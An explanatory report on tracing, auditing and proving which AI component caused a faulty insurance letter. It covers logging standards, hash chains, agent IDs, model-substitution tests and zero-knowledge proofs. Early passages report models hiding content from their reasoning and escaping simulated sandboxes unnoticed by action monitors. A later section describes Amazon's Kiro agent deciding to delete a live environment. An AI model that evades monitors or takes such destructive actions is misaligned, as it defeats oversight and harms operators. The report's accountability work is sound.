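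The record is useful only if the model does its thinking in it. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked but relied on properties, such as written reasoning, that might not last. By December, it had found several of these properties weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

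The Chinese news site ifeng gives some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes or less. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

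Given these results, an investigator can no longer assume that a hard task forced the model to write down the steps that mattered. A model might settle an insurance claim without recording any of the decisive reasoning, even if a person would need ten minutes to assess it. The results don't show that written reasoning is usually misleading, however. Solving a problem silently when asked is different from choosing to, and a model that writes out its working may still depend on it.

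A record of actions is not always enough on its own. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Even a developer with every record may be unable to finish an investigation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported misbehaviour by its agents that it could describe but not satisfactorily explain.

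Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. This is a stronger demand than asking for a better explanation after each incident, since developers might have to give up some performance to keep a readable record.

### What the insurer would gain and lose

Suppose the insurer replaced its four components with one model that reads the form, chooses the policy and writes the letter. If a letter wrongly promised payment, the insurer would have one developer to complain to. It could also send the same claim to the model a hundred times, count the wrong letters and repeat the test with the previous version. If only the new version made the mistake, the insurer could attribute the failure to the update without understanding how the network works.

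This test works only if the insurer knows which configuration it is testing. In August 2025, two customers who asked for Sonnet 4 could reach servers configured differently, even though nobody had deliberately substituted another model. The insurer would need the developer to record which server, settings and sampling code handled each claim, and to keep the old version available.

More seriously, the insurer could no longer judge the work before the letter was finished, because there would be no handovers to inspect. In TraceElephant, a single agent's faults were about as easy to find as those of agent teams, but that agent had named modules and left a readable record of its commands and edits.

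The insurer could recover some of this by having the model write out the date of the damage and the policy it was using before it wrote the letter. Software could check both against the insurer's files. To find out whether the letter depended on them, the insurer could change the date to one the policy did not cover and let the model continue. If the model still wrote a letter promising payment, it probably had not used the stated date, and checking that date would not have prevented the failure.

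## Logs and provenance records that span several vendors

With four suppliers, the insurer can read what each component passes to the next, which it couldn't do inside a single model, but each company keeps its own logs under its own reference numbers. To explain one letter, an investigator might have to match four sets of records by timestamp. A provenance record lists the models, inputs and earlier steps that produced an output. To help in a dispute, it has to follow the letter from company to company, and nobody should be able to change it later without the others noticing.

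### What the insurer would need to record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce for monitoring. Its conventions for generative AI list the fields a program can record and how strongly the project recommends each one. The table compares the record the insurer needs with two of the project's documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and the field list in *Gen AI*. Software records an opt-in field only if somebody turns it on.

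| Field | What it would hold for the burst pipe letter | OpenTelemetry's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One code that all four suppliers use for this letter | Uses a separate web standard |
| Parent and child steps | Which step called the retriever | Uses the same standard |
| Exact inputs and outputs | The date the retriever received, the letter the model wrote | Opt-in |
| Retrieved documents | The policy wording, its version and its dates in force | Opt-in, with no field for the version |
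| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | First required if available, second recommended |
| Configuration | Sampling settings and standing instructions | Most settings recommended, instructions opt-in |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name, what it received and what it returned | Name recommended, the rest opt-in |
| Permissions | Which files each component could open, and who allowed it | No field |
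| Human approval | Who approved the letter and what they saw | No field |

The only fields OpenTelemetry requires for every successful model call are the kind of operation and the provider's name. The insurer could therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of what the drafting model read or wrote. Recording inputs is opt-in because they often contain personal data, but the TraceElephant experiments found that they are among the most useful evidence.

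OpenTelemetry's suggested record for each retrieved document has an identifier and a relevance score but no version. In the burst pipe case, if last year's policy and the current one share an identifier, the trace could look the same whichever one the retriever supplied. The insurer would need to add the version to the trace, preferably with a copy of the text.

The provider name in a log can also be wrong, because many platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the name should therefore reflect only the information available to the recording software. The field for the model that answered should contain the model's exact name, but this does not prove which model ran.

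These conventions are still changing. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that in August the project still labelled them "Development" and had not released an official version. Two suppliers that both use OpenTelemetry can therefore give the same field different names, so the insurer should specify a version in its contracts.

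### Following one letter through four companies

Distributed tracing produces linked records like those that helped students find faults in the TrainTicket booking system. The usual format is W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), which the web standards consortium has since adopted as a full Recommendation.

When the insurer's system starts work on a claim, it creates a random 32-character identifier for the run and a 16-character identifier for its own step. It sends both to the retriever with the request. The retriever keeps the run identifier, records the insurer's step as the parent of its own, and creates a new step identifier to send to anything it calls. An investigator who collects every record with the same run identifier can rebuild the order of calls, even if the companies use different tracing products.

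Matching records by a shared identifier can fail between companies. W3C allows a service to start a new identifier for privacy reasons, for example when a request comes from outside, though it asks tracing vendors to minimize such restarts. If the retriever's supplier did this, its records would no longer match the insurer's. The supplier could prevent this by recording the old identifier next to the new one.

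A service may also not record the request at all. Recording everything is expensive at high volume, so many systems keep only a sample, perhaps one run in a hundred. If the insurer's four suppliers each chose their own 1% at random, only one letter in 100 million would have a complete trace. The W3C format therefore includes a flag indicating that the caller may have recorded the run, so later services can record it too. But the flag is only a recommendation, and a service under heavy load can ignore it.

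### Making later changes visible

Suppose the four suppliers have kept full records, and the retriever's supplier later edits its entry to say that it supplied the current policy. A hash chain can expose the edit. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code is calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code.

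In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its code is the remainder after dividing (7 × the previous code + the entry) by 101. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. The retriever's entry is 25, for the 2025 policy, and its supplier later changes it to 26.

| Entry | Original number | Original code | Number after the edit | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader extracts the date | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
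| 2. Retriever supplies a policy | 25 | 61 | 26 | 62 |
| 3. Model drafts the letter | 60 | 83 | 60 | 90 |
| 4. Checker passes the letter | 12 | 88 | 12 | 36 |

If the supplier changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates its code gets 62 instead of the stored 61. If it also replaces the 61, the third entry's code no longer matches. The supplier could recalculate the whole chain, but the last code would then be 36 instead of 88, and an insurer that had kept the original code would know that something had changed.

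The toy function is easy to cheat because changing 25 to 126 leaves every code the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes. No one has published two texts that share a SHA-256 code.

Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating many others, which might contain other customers' claims. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four entries, the log's owner hashes each one, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and then hashes the two pair codes together to get a single code called the root. To show that the second entry was in the log, the retriever's supplier reveals that entry, the code of the first, and the joint code of the third and fourth. An investigator who knows the root can recalculate it from those three items and check that it matches. For a log with a million entries, the supplier would reveal only about 20 codes along with the entry.

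Digital signatures show who made an entry. A supplier signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The supplier can still write and sign a second version, but an insurer that kept the first can show that the supplier signed two conflicting accounts. To prove when a record existed, the insurer can send the root each night to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The service never receives the claims, and any later change to that day's log would produce a different root.

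None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the retriever's supplier recorded at the time that it had supplied the 2026 policy, but had supplied the 2025 one, the chain would preserve the false entry unchanged. The best protection is to have the suppliers on both sides of each interface record the handover. The drafting model's supplier would then have logged a 2025 policy as its input, and the investigator could tell from the contradiction where to look. The two entries would not show which supplier's account was true, unless the retriever had signed the document it sent.

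The chain also remains valid if a supplier never records a step. The supplier can delete the most recent entries too, since a chain that stops at entry 83 is just as consistent as one that continues to 88. Others can detect the omission only if they have a record of the missing step or a later code. The supplier could also show one version of its log to the insurer and another to a regulator, and they would discover this only by comparing the codes they had received.

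### Identifying the agent and its authority

A trace entry that names "the drafting agent" may not identify which copy was involved, because the supplier could be running thousands for different customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one conversation with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently if their instructions differ or an attacker has taken over one of them. Existing access tokens usually identify only a user or a device.

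Their ID combines a unique identifier with information about the instance, such as the system's documentation, its safety certificates or earlier incidents. It can also link an instance to any others it has created. If the insurer's drafting agent started a second agent to look for exclusions, and that agent missed one, an investigator could trace the second agent back to the first.

The ID has to be hard to fake. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections deal with the first attack, and signatures deal with the second. Dealing with the third requires a secure link between the ID and the instance's output. They recommend limited experiments with IDs for now, mainly where AI systems make payments or contact people.

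An agent cannot pay compensation, so the record also needs to identify a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which means verifying a legal person's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. The person bound to the agent is not necessarily responsible for everything it does, since the manager who reviewed its work or the company that employed them might share responsibility.

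The insurer should record who gave an agent authority, what that authority covered and when it expired. If the drafting agent passes some of its authority to another agent, the insurer should record that too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a designated human owner for every AI identity and tamper-evident records of significant actions. Like Thompson's overseers, the owner would be answerable before anything went wrong.

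Companies can already buy services that manage agents' identities and access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal from November, lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager among them. It concludes that current products and protocols still leave a gap in legal attribution, though it also proposes its own system to fill that gap. The wider standards are at an earlier stage. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found it too early to judge whether agent identity frameworks would work at scale. An agent ID is of little use to the insurer if its suppliers' systems do not recognise it. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported that standards for agent monitoring data were emerging, but that most monitoring tools still worked only inside individual systems.

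### Signed models and signed content

A developer can also hash a model's files and sign the hash, so that anyone who downloads the files can check that they match the developer's release. If the insurer ran the drafting model on its own computers, this check would help it rule out a corrupted or altered copy. The check helps much less when a supplier runs the model, because the insurer receives only text and cannot tell from a signed file which model produced it.

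Content credentials do something similar for outputs. Under the C2PA standard, a program attaches a signed statement about a file's origin to the file. The insurer could use one to record which system wrote a letter and link the letter to that system's ID. But as Chan and colleagues point out, anyone can strip this metadata from a file, and the credential would not survive if the insurer printed the letter. A customer could use a surviving credential to check that the letter came from the insurer, but not to find out why it was wrong.

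### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

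Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of permissions) had been set up wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it.

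The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was at least partly about which part of the company was affected.

The two accounts of the December interruption are largely compatible. If Kiro chose to delete the environment and the role allowed it to, either narrower permissions or a better decision by Kiro would have prevented the interruption. The explanation "user error, not AI" reflects only the first of these fixes. Peer review is a third. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems,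 which suggests both a user's mistake and a missing safeguard in the organisation.

The most useful evidence would be the record of approvals. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users decide which actions it can take. There are then at least four possibilities:

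| What the record might show | Where it would place the fault |
|---|---|
| An engineer read the plan to delete the environment and approved it | Mainly with the engineer |
| Somebody had already turned off approval requests for such actions | With that decision, and with Kiro's choice to delete |
| Kiro asked for approval without mentioning the deletion | Mainly with Kiro |
| Kiro deleted the environment without an approval its settings required | With Kiro |

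To tell these apart, an investigator would need the engineer's instructions, Kiro's settings, the text of any approval request, the reply to it, and the command Kiro ran. The role's history would show who had widened its permissions and whether they had meant to. OpenTelemetry's fields could hold the instructions and the command if someone had turned them on, but the list has no field for the approval or the permissions.

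Amazon probably has much of this information. It wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether Kiro followed its settings. Even with them, people could disagree about whether a tool is at fault for deleting a live system when it had permission to do so.

### Objections to keeping full records

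An insurance claim can contain medical details, addresses and bank accounts, and copying it into four companies' logs would create four more places it could leak from. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping the text in its own encrypted storage and sharing only the hashes. It should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could recover a date of birth from its hash by trying every possible date. The chain remains valid when the insurer deletes the text and the random number. But a hash can only confirm a copy that somebody still has, so the insurer should keep the text for as long as customers can dispute a claim.

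Suppliers may object that full records would reveal trade secrets, such as the retriever's ranking method or the drafting model's instructions. For most disputes, the insurer needs only the component's version and the data that crossed each interface, which it has usually already seen. The supplier can keep its internal records private and give the insurer a hash of them on the day they are made. If the dispute later depends on the ranking method, an independent expert can read the original records and check that they match the hash. The contract has to require this disclosure in advance, because a supplier that expects to lose has little reason to volunteer it.

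Storage cost is a stronger reason for a search engine to discard logs than for an insurer. Suppose the insurer sends a million letters a year and keeps 100 kilobytes of text for each, storing every policy document only once. That comes to about 100 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Keeping only the failed runs would save some space, but it would discard the records of letters that wrongly promise payment, because those runs look successful until someone notices the mistake, perhaps months later. The insurer should keep records of every run because its decisions affect people's money. European law already requires logs for some AI systems.

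The hardest objection is that the party under suspicion often writes the record. According to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it, so the edit may have been an honest correction. A hash chain with outside timestamps would have made it hard to hide that an earlier version existed, though it would not have prevented the edit.

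Independent copies are the best protection, as the recovered crash data in the *Benavides* case showed. The insurer can get similar protection by having each supplier sign its output and send the insurer a copy during the run, before anyone knows that the letter is wrong. This works less well inside a single company such as Amazon, which may control every copy. The insurer may also be at fault for failing to send the retriever its new policies, so the suppliers should keep signed copies of what they received from it.

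## Auditing whether the named model gave the answer

Signed records let the insurer prove which model its supplier named at the time, but not that this model wrote the letter. The drafting model's supplier might be buying access from a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The trace would then identify a developer whose model never processed the claim. An investigator therefore has to establish which model was running before asking whether it made a mistake.

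### How the served model can differ

Model substitution means answering a customer with a different model from the one named, or with an altered version of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the main forms. A provider might use a smaller model from the same family, another company's model, a version with extra training, or a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Answers can also change when the provider edits the system prompt, turns off reasoning, alters the sampling settings or returns a cached answer to a similar earlier question.

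Some of these changes are deceptive and others are ordinary engineering. A provider that sells a small free model under the name of an expensive one is misleading its customers. A provider that runs the developer's official 8-bit version may be doing nothing wrong, depending on what it promised. Bugs can also alter answers, as Anthropic's routing error did. An outside test can detect a difference but not its cause.

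### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's answers vary, one odd answer proves little. An auditor instead collects many answers from the service and compares them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both follow the same distribution:

P_service(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) for every test prompt x

P(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The auditor rejects this hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

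Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, and then calculate:

MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose an auditor asks the trusted copy and the service three times each whether a burst pipe is covered, and treats each word as a token.

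| Source | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | not covered | not covered | not insured |
| Service | fully covered | fully covered | not covered |

Two answers from the same source match in 4/3 positions on average, compared with 1 for two answers from different sources. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 = 2/3, whereas identical models would average zero. To see whether 2/3 is unusually high, the auditor computes the MMD for every way of dividing the six answers into two groups of three. Four of the ten divisions give at least 2/3, so the p-value is 0.4. Six answers are far too few to support an accusation.

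Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It detected complete swaps more reliably, catching every one in their trials unless both models belonged to the Llama family.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (one company's service for one model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, though the researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publication. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change answers.

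These results describe services from more than two years ago, and a failure did not necessarily mean that a service had used a different model. For example, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, but a changed sampling setting could also cause that.

### Mixing models and recognising the test

Cai and colleagues compared several ways of detecting model substitution, focusing on quantized models because they are cheap to run and behave much like the original.

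| Method | What they found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | About 50% accuracy at separating original from quantized models, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It named its family at best, and a system prompt could usually make it claim another |
| Compare answers with MMD | Less than a 20% chance of detecting quantization in smaller models |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8% |
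| Turn off random sampling and look for identical answers | Services' answers never exactly matched those from a local copy |
| Compare the probabilities of individual tokens | More sensitive, but hardware affects the numbers and many providers hide them |

A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, the MMD test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. This is because MMD is a squared distance. If a share ε of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected score falls to ε² of its full value, which is 4% when ε is 20%.

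A provider can also learn to recognise test questions, answer those with the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. Benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their questions are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses queries that don't stand out from normal traffic. The test ranks each of the service's responses against many from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

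### Resellers in 2026

Later studies examined companies that resell access to other developers' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models by features of their answers such as accuracy, length and structure. They identified 97% of the responses from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. At the nine resellers that offered the model, the share ranged from 97% down to 13%. Lin and colleagues treat the low figures as a sign that resellers may have substituted another model, since they could not see how the resellers handled requests.

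Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models in countries where the developers do not. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, this test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

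Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One service's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But the same service's GPT-5 mini resembled the larger GPT-5, a mismatch that cost-cutting probably doesn't explain.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a fingerprint can be evidence of which model is running, but doesn't prove it or establish the operator's intent.

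### One set of weights, many vendors

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so customers can buy the same model from many vendors. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that results varied widely between vendors. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which the company published with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, attributes a significant share of complaints about poor benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. The company then found more subtle differences between its own service and those of many other vendors.

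vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account, shows that such differences can be large even when no one is being dishonest. vLLM is open-source software for running models. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the published Kimi K2 weights running on vLLM made 218. The engineer traced most of the gap to how vLLM prepared prompts. For security, vLLM passed on only the settings that a model's formatting code declared. Kimi's code accepted one setting without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it and left out the marker for the start of the model's reply.

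Either side could have fixed this. Moonshot declared the setting, and the engineer also proposed a change to vLLM. After this and other repairs, successful calls rose to about 1,000. In many of the remaining errors, the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a separate component that prevents this, so the official reference was also a pipeline and not just the model.

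Moonshot has since published a set of vendor tests that check the sampling settings before measuring quality. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, but most of the tests are open source, so vendors can repeat them.

### Allowing for honest changes

Differences in behaviour between services that honestly run the same model are especially common in coding agents, because the provider often chooses the system prompt and the reasoning mode. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that existing tests compare a service with only one configuration of the named model. When an honest service turned off reasoning, the MMD test and the rank test flagged it every time. Collecting more answers makes this problem worse, because the change in behaviour is real and more data makes it easier to detect.

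CertClaim starts from a list of configurations the provider may use, six to nine for each model in the experiments. The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration and compares it with the service. The evidence includes how the agent works through coding tasks, such as when it edits files or runs tests, and its answers to separate probe questions. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence.

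This simplified example uses invented p-values and a 5% threshold. The combined value is twice the smaller p-value, which corrects for testing two kinds of evidence.

| Configuration | Coding tasks | Probe questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

The results on the coding tasks fit a model with reasoning on, while those on the probes fit one with reasoning off. An honest service would have used one configuration throughout, and neither configuration fits both sets of results, so the auditor rejects the claim. An auditor who judged the two sets separately might accept both explanations.

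Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On Qwen3.5-27B, comparing the evidence with only the default configuration flagged 68.6% of honest audits, while comparing it with the full list of configurations flagged 1.4%. Across the 18 test settings, CertClaim detected an average of 97% of substitutes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Blends of the named model and a closely related one were the hardest to detect.

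Mixing answers from the genuine model and a substitute was less effective against CertClaim than against the earlier MMD test. When half the traffic went to a substitute, one batch of coding tasks was enough to detect it in at least 88% of audits. Providers evaded detection more effectively by recognising the auditor's probes and sending them to the genuine model. When the genuine model answered half of the probes, detection of a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%. A provider could recognise artificial coding tasks by their wording, but had little success when the auditor used real bug reports from projects that customers were working on.

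The guarantee against false accusations holds only if the list of permitted configurations is complete and the provider keeps to one of them throughout the audit. It also requires a trustworthy reference, which for a closed model is usually the developer's own service. The test can therefore catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer that changes the model everywhere at once.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

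Many services hide a model's full reasoning but show a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use this summary to carry a hidden mark. Their system, SUMMARK, assigns each model a secret set containing about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those tokens more often. To check a summary, the auditor counts them and calculates:

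score = (number found − number expected) / standard deviation

If genuine summaries of a certain length contain 45 of these tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary of that length with 31 gets a score of −2.8. A low enough score suggests that another model wrote the summary.

SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions in maths, 97.5% in general questions and all of them in coding, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The main tests used small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average detection in maths fell to 79% when the researchers rewrote the summaries using a second language. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the mark passed 63% of the time.

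Unlike the tests that need many answers, SUMMARK can assess the summary attached to one disputed letter. But the provider has to install the add-on beforehand, and the mark covers only the summary, so a dishonest provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the letter.

### What an audit can say about one letter

Suppose an audit finds that the insurer's supplier used a cheaper model for 20% of its letters. If the cheaper model gets 3% of letters wrong and the named model gets 1% wrong, then of every 1,000 letters, the cheaper model writes 200 and gets 6 wrong, while the named model writes 800 and gets 8 wrong. A wrong letter is still more likely to have come from the named model. The audit would be good evidence that the supplier broke its promise, but it wouldn't reliably identify which model wrote a particular letter.

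An audit after a complaint may also come too late, because the supplier could have changed models since. The insurer should test the service regularly with claims that look like its normal requests, and keep the answers. To link a particular answer to a particular model, the insurer would need evidence created when the model ran, such as a cryptographic proof or a statement signed by the hardware.

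Even proof that the supplier substituted another model would not show that the substitution caused the mistake. In the burst pipe case, the insurer could give the named model the same form and superseded policy a hundred times. The named model would very probably produce a letter promising payment too, because the policy it received covered the damage. The supplier would then owe the insurer an explanation, and perhaps a refund, for using the wrong model, but the retriever and the checker would still be at fault for the letter.

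## Proving cryptographically which model produced an output

Unlike a statistical audit, a cryptographic proof can settle which model wrote the burst pipe letter. It shows that a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, produced this letter from this input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything about the weights, which many developers keep secret.

Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, averages about nine seconds for the same number when it batches requests.

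### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A proof is only useful if checking these multiplications takes much less work than doing them. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple method for such a check in 1977.

Suppose a supplier has to multiply A = [1 2; 3 4] by B = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct answer is [19 22; 43 50], but the supplier returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If r is (1, 1):

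- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The results differ, so C is wrong. If the verifier had picked (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the verifier would have missed the error. A wrong answer passes a single check at most half the time, but passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million attempts. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs 64 billion multiplications and each check needs 48 million.

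Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights.

### The sum-check protocol

Each number in C is a sum of products, and a verifier can use random multipliers to combine all these sums into one long sum. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier confirm the total without adding up the terms.

For example, the terms 2, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 17, and the formula g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1.

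1. The prover (here, the supplier) claims that the total is 17. It adds up the terms for both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5 + 7x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The formula 5 + 7x then gives 75, so the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) and g(10, 1) add up to 75.
3. The prover sends 32 + 11y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 32 and 43, and confirms that they add up to 75.
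4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The formula 32 + 11y gives 76, and the verifier checks that g(10, 4) is also 76.

If the prover had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a different formula in the first step, such as 5 + 8x. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then need another false formula in the next round, and the last check would very probably expose it. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds, and the verifier still checks only one value of the original formula at the end.

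### From a letter to a proof

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. A zero-knowledge proof of inference usually has five stages:

1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that it calculates from the weights. Like the hash of a signed model file, it ties the provider to one exact set of weights. The provider can also use it later to prove a single value calculated from the weights without revealing the rest.
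2. **Write the computation as equations.** Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider rounds the model's decimals to multiples of a small unit. The equations link the values in each layer of the model to those in the next.
3. **Prove the matrix multiplications.** The prover starts from the output and uses the sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it. As *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* explains, this avoids an expensive commitment to every intermediate result. The value that the verifier needs at the end of a sum-check comes from the commitment to the weights.
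4. **Look up the remaining steps in tables.** Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not simple additions or multiplications. The prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. For a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table would contain (−1, 0) but not (−1, 1).
5. **Verify the proof.** In the example above, the verifier chose the random numbers. In practice the prover gets them by hashing the proof so far, which makes them very hard to manipulate. The insurer therefore doesn't have to take part, and anyone can check the finished file later.

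Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the final check as:

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject

A is the model's architecture, x is the input, y is the output, Com(W) is the commitment to the weights W, and π is the proof. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce y from x.

The formula does not include the model's name, so a reseller could commit to a cheap model, sell it under an expensive model's name and supply a valid proof with every letter. The insurer therefore needs a commitment from the model's developer or, for an open-weight model, one that someone has recomputed from the published files. Gong and colleagues also show that a provider can pass off a small model as a large one if customers know only the architecture and the provider's own commitment.

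### How fast the proofs have become

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al., 2025) reported proving inference for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, at least 185 times faster than two earlier systems. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has about 124 million parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, whereas DeepProve covers every token the model generates.

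| System | What it proved | Speed | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| NANOZK | Part of one layer at GPT-2's scale | 43 seconds, including setup | 23 milliseconds, 6.9 KB |
| DeepProve | Full answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
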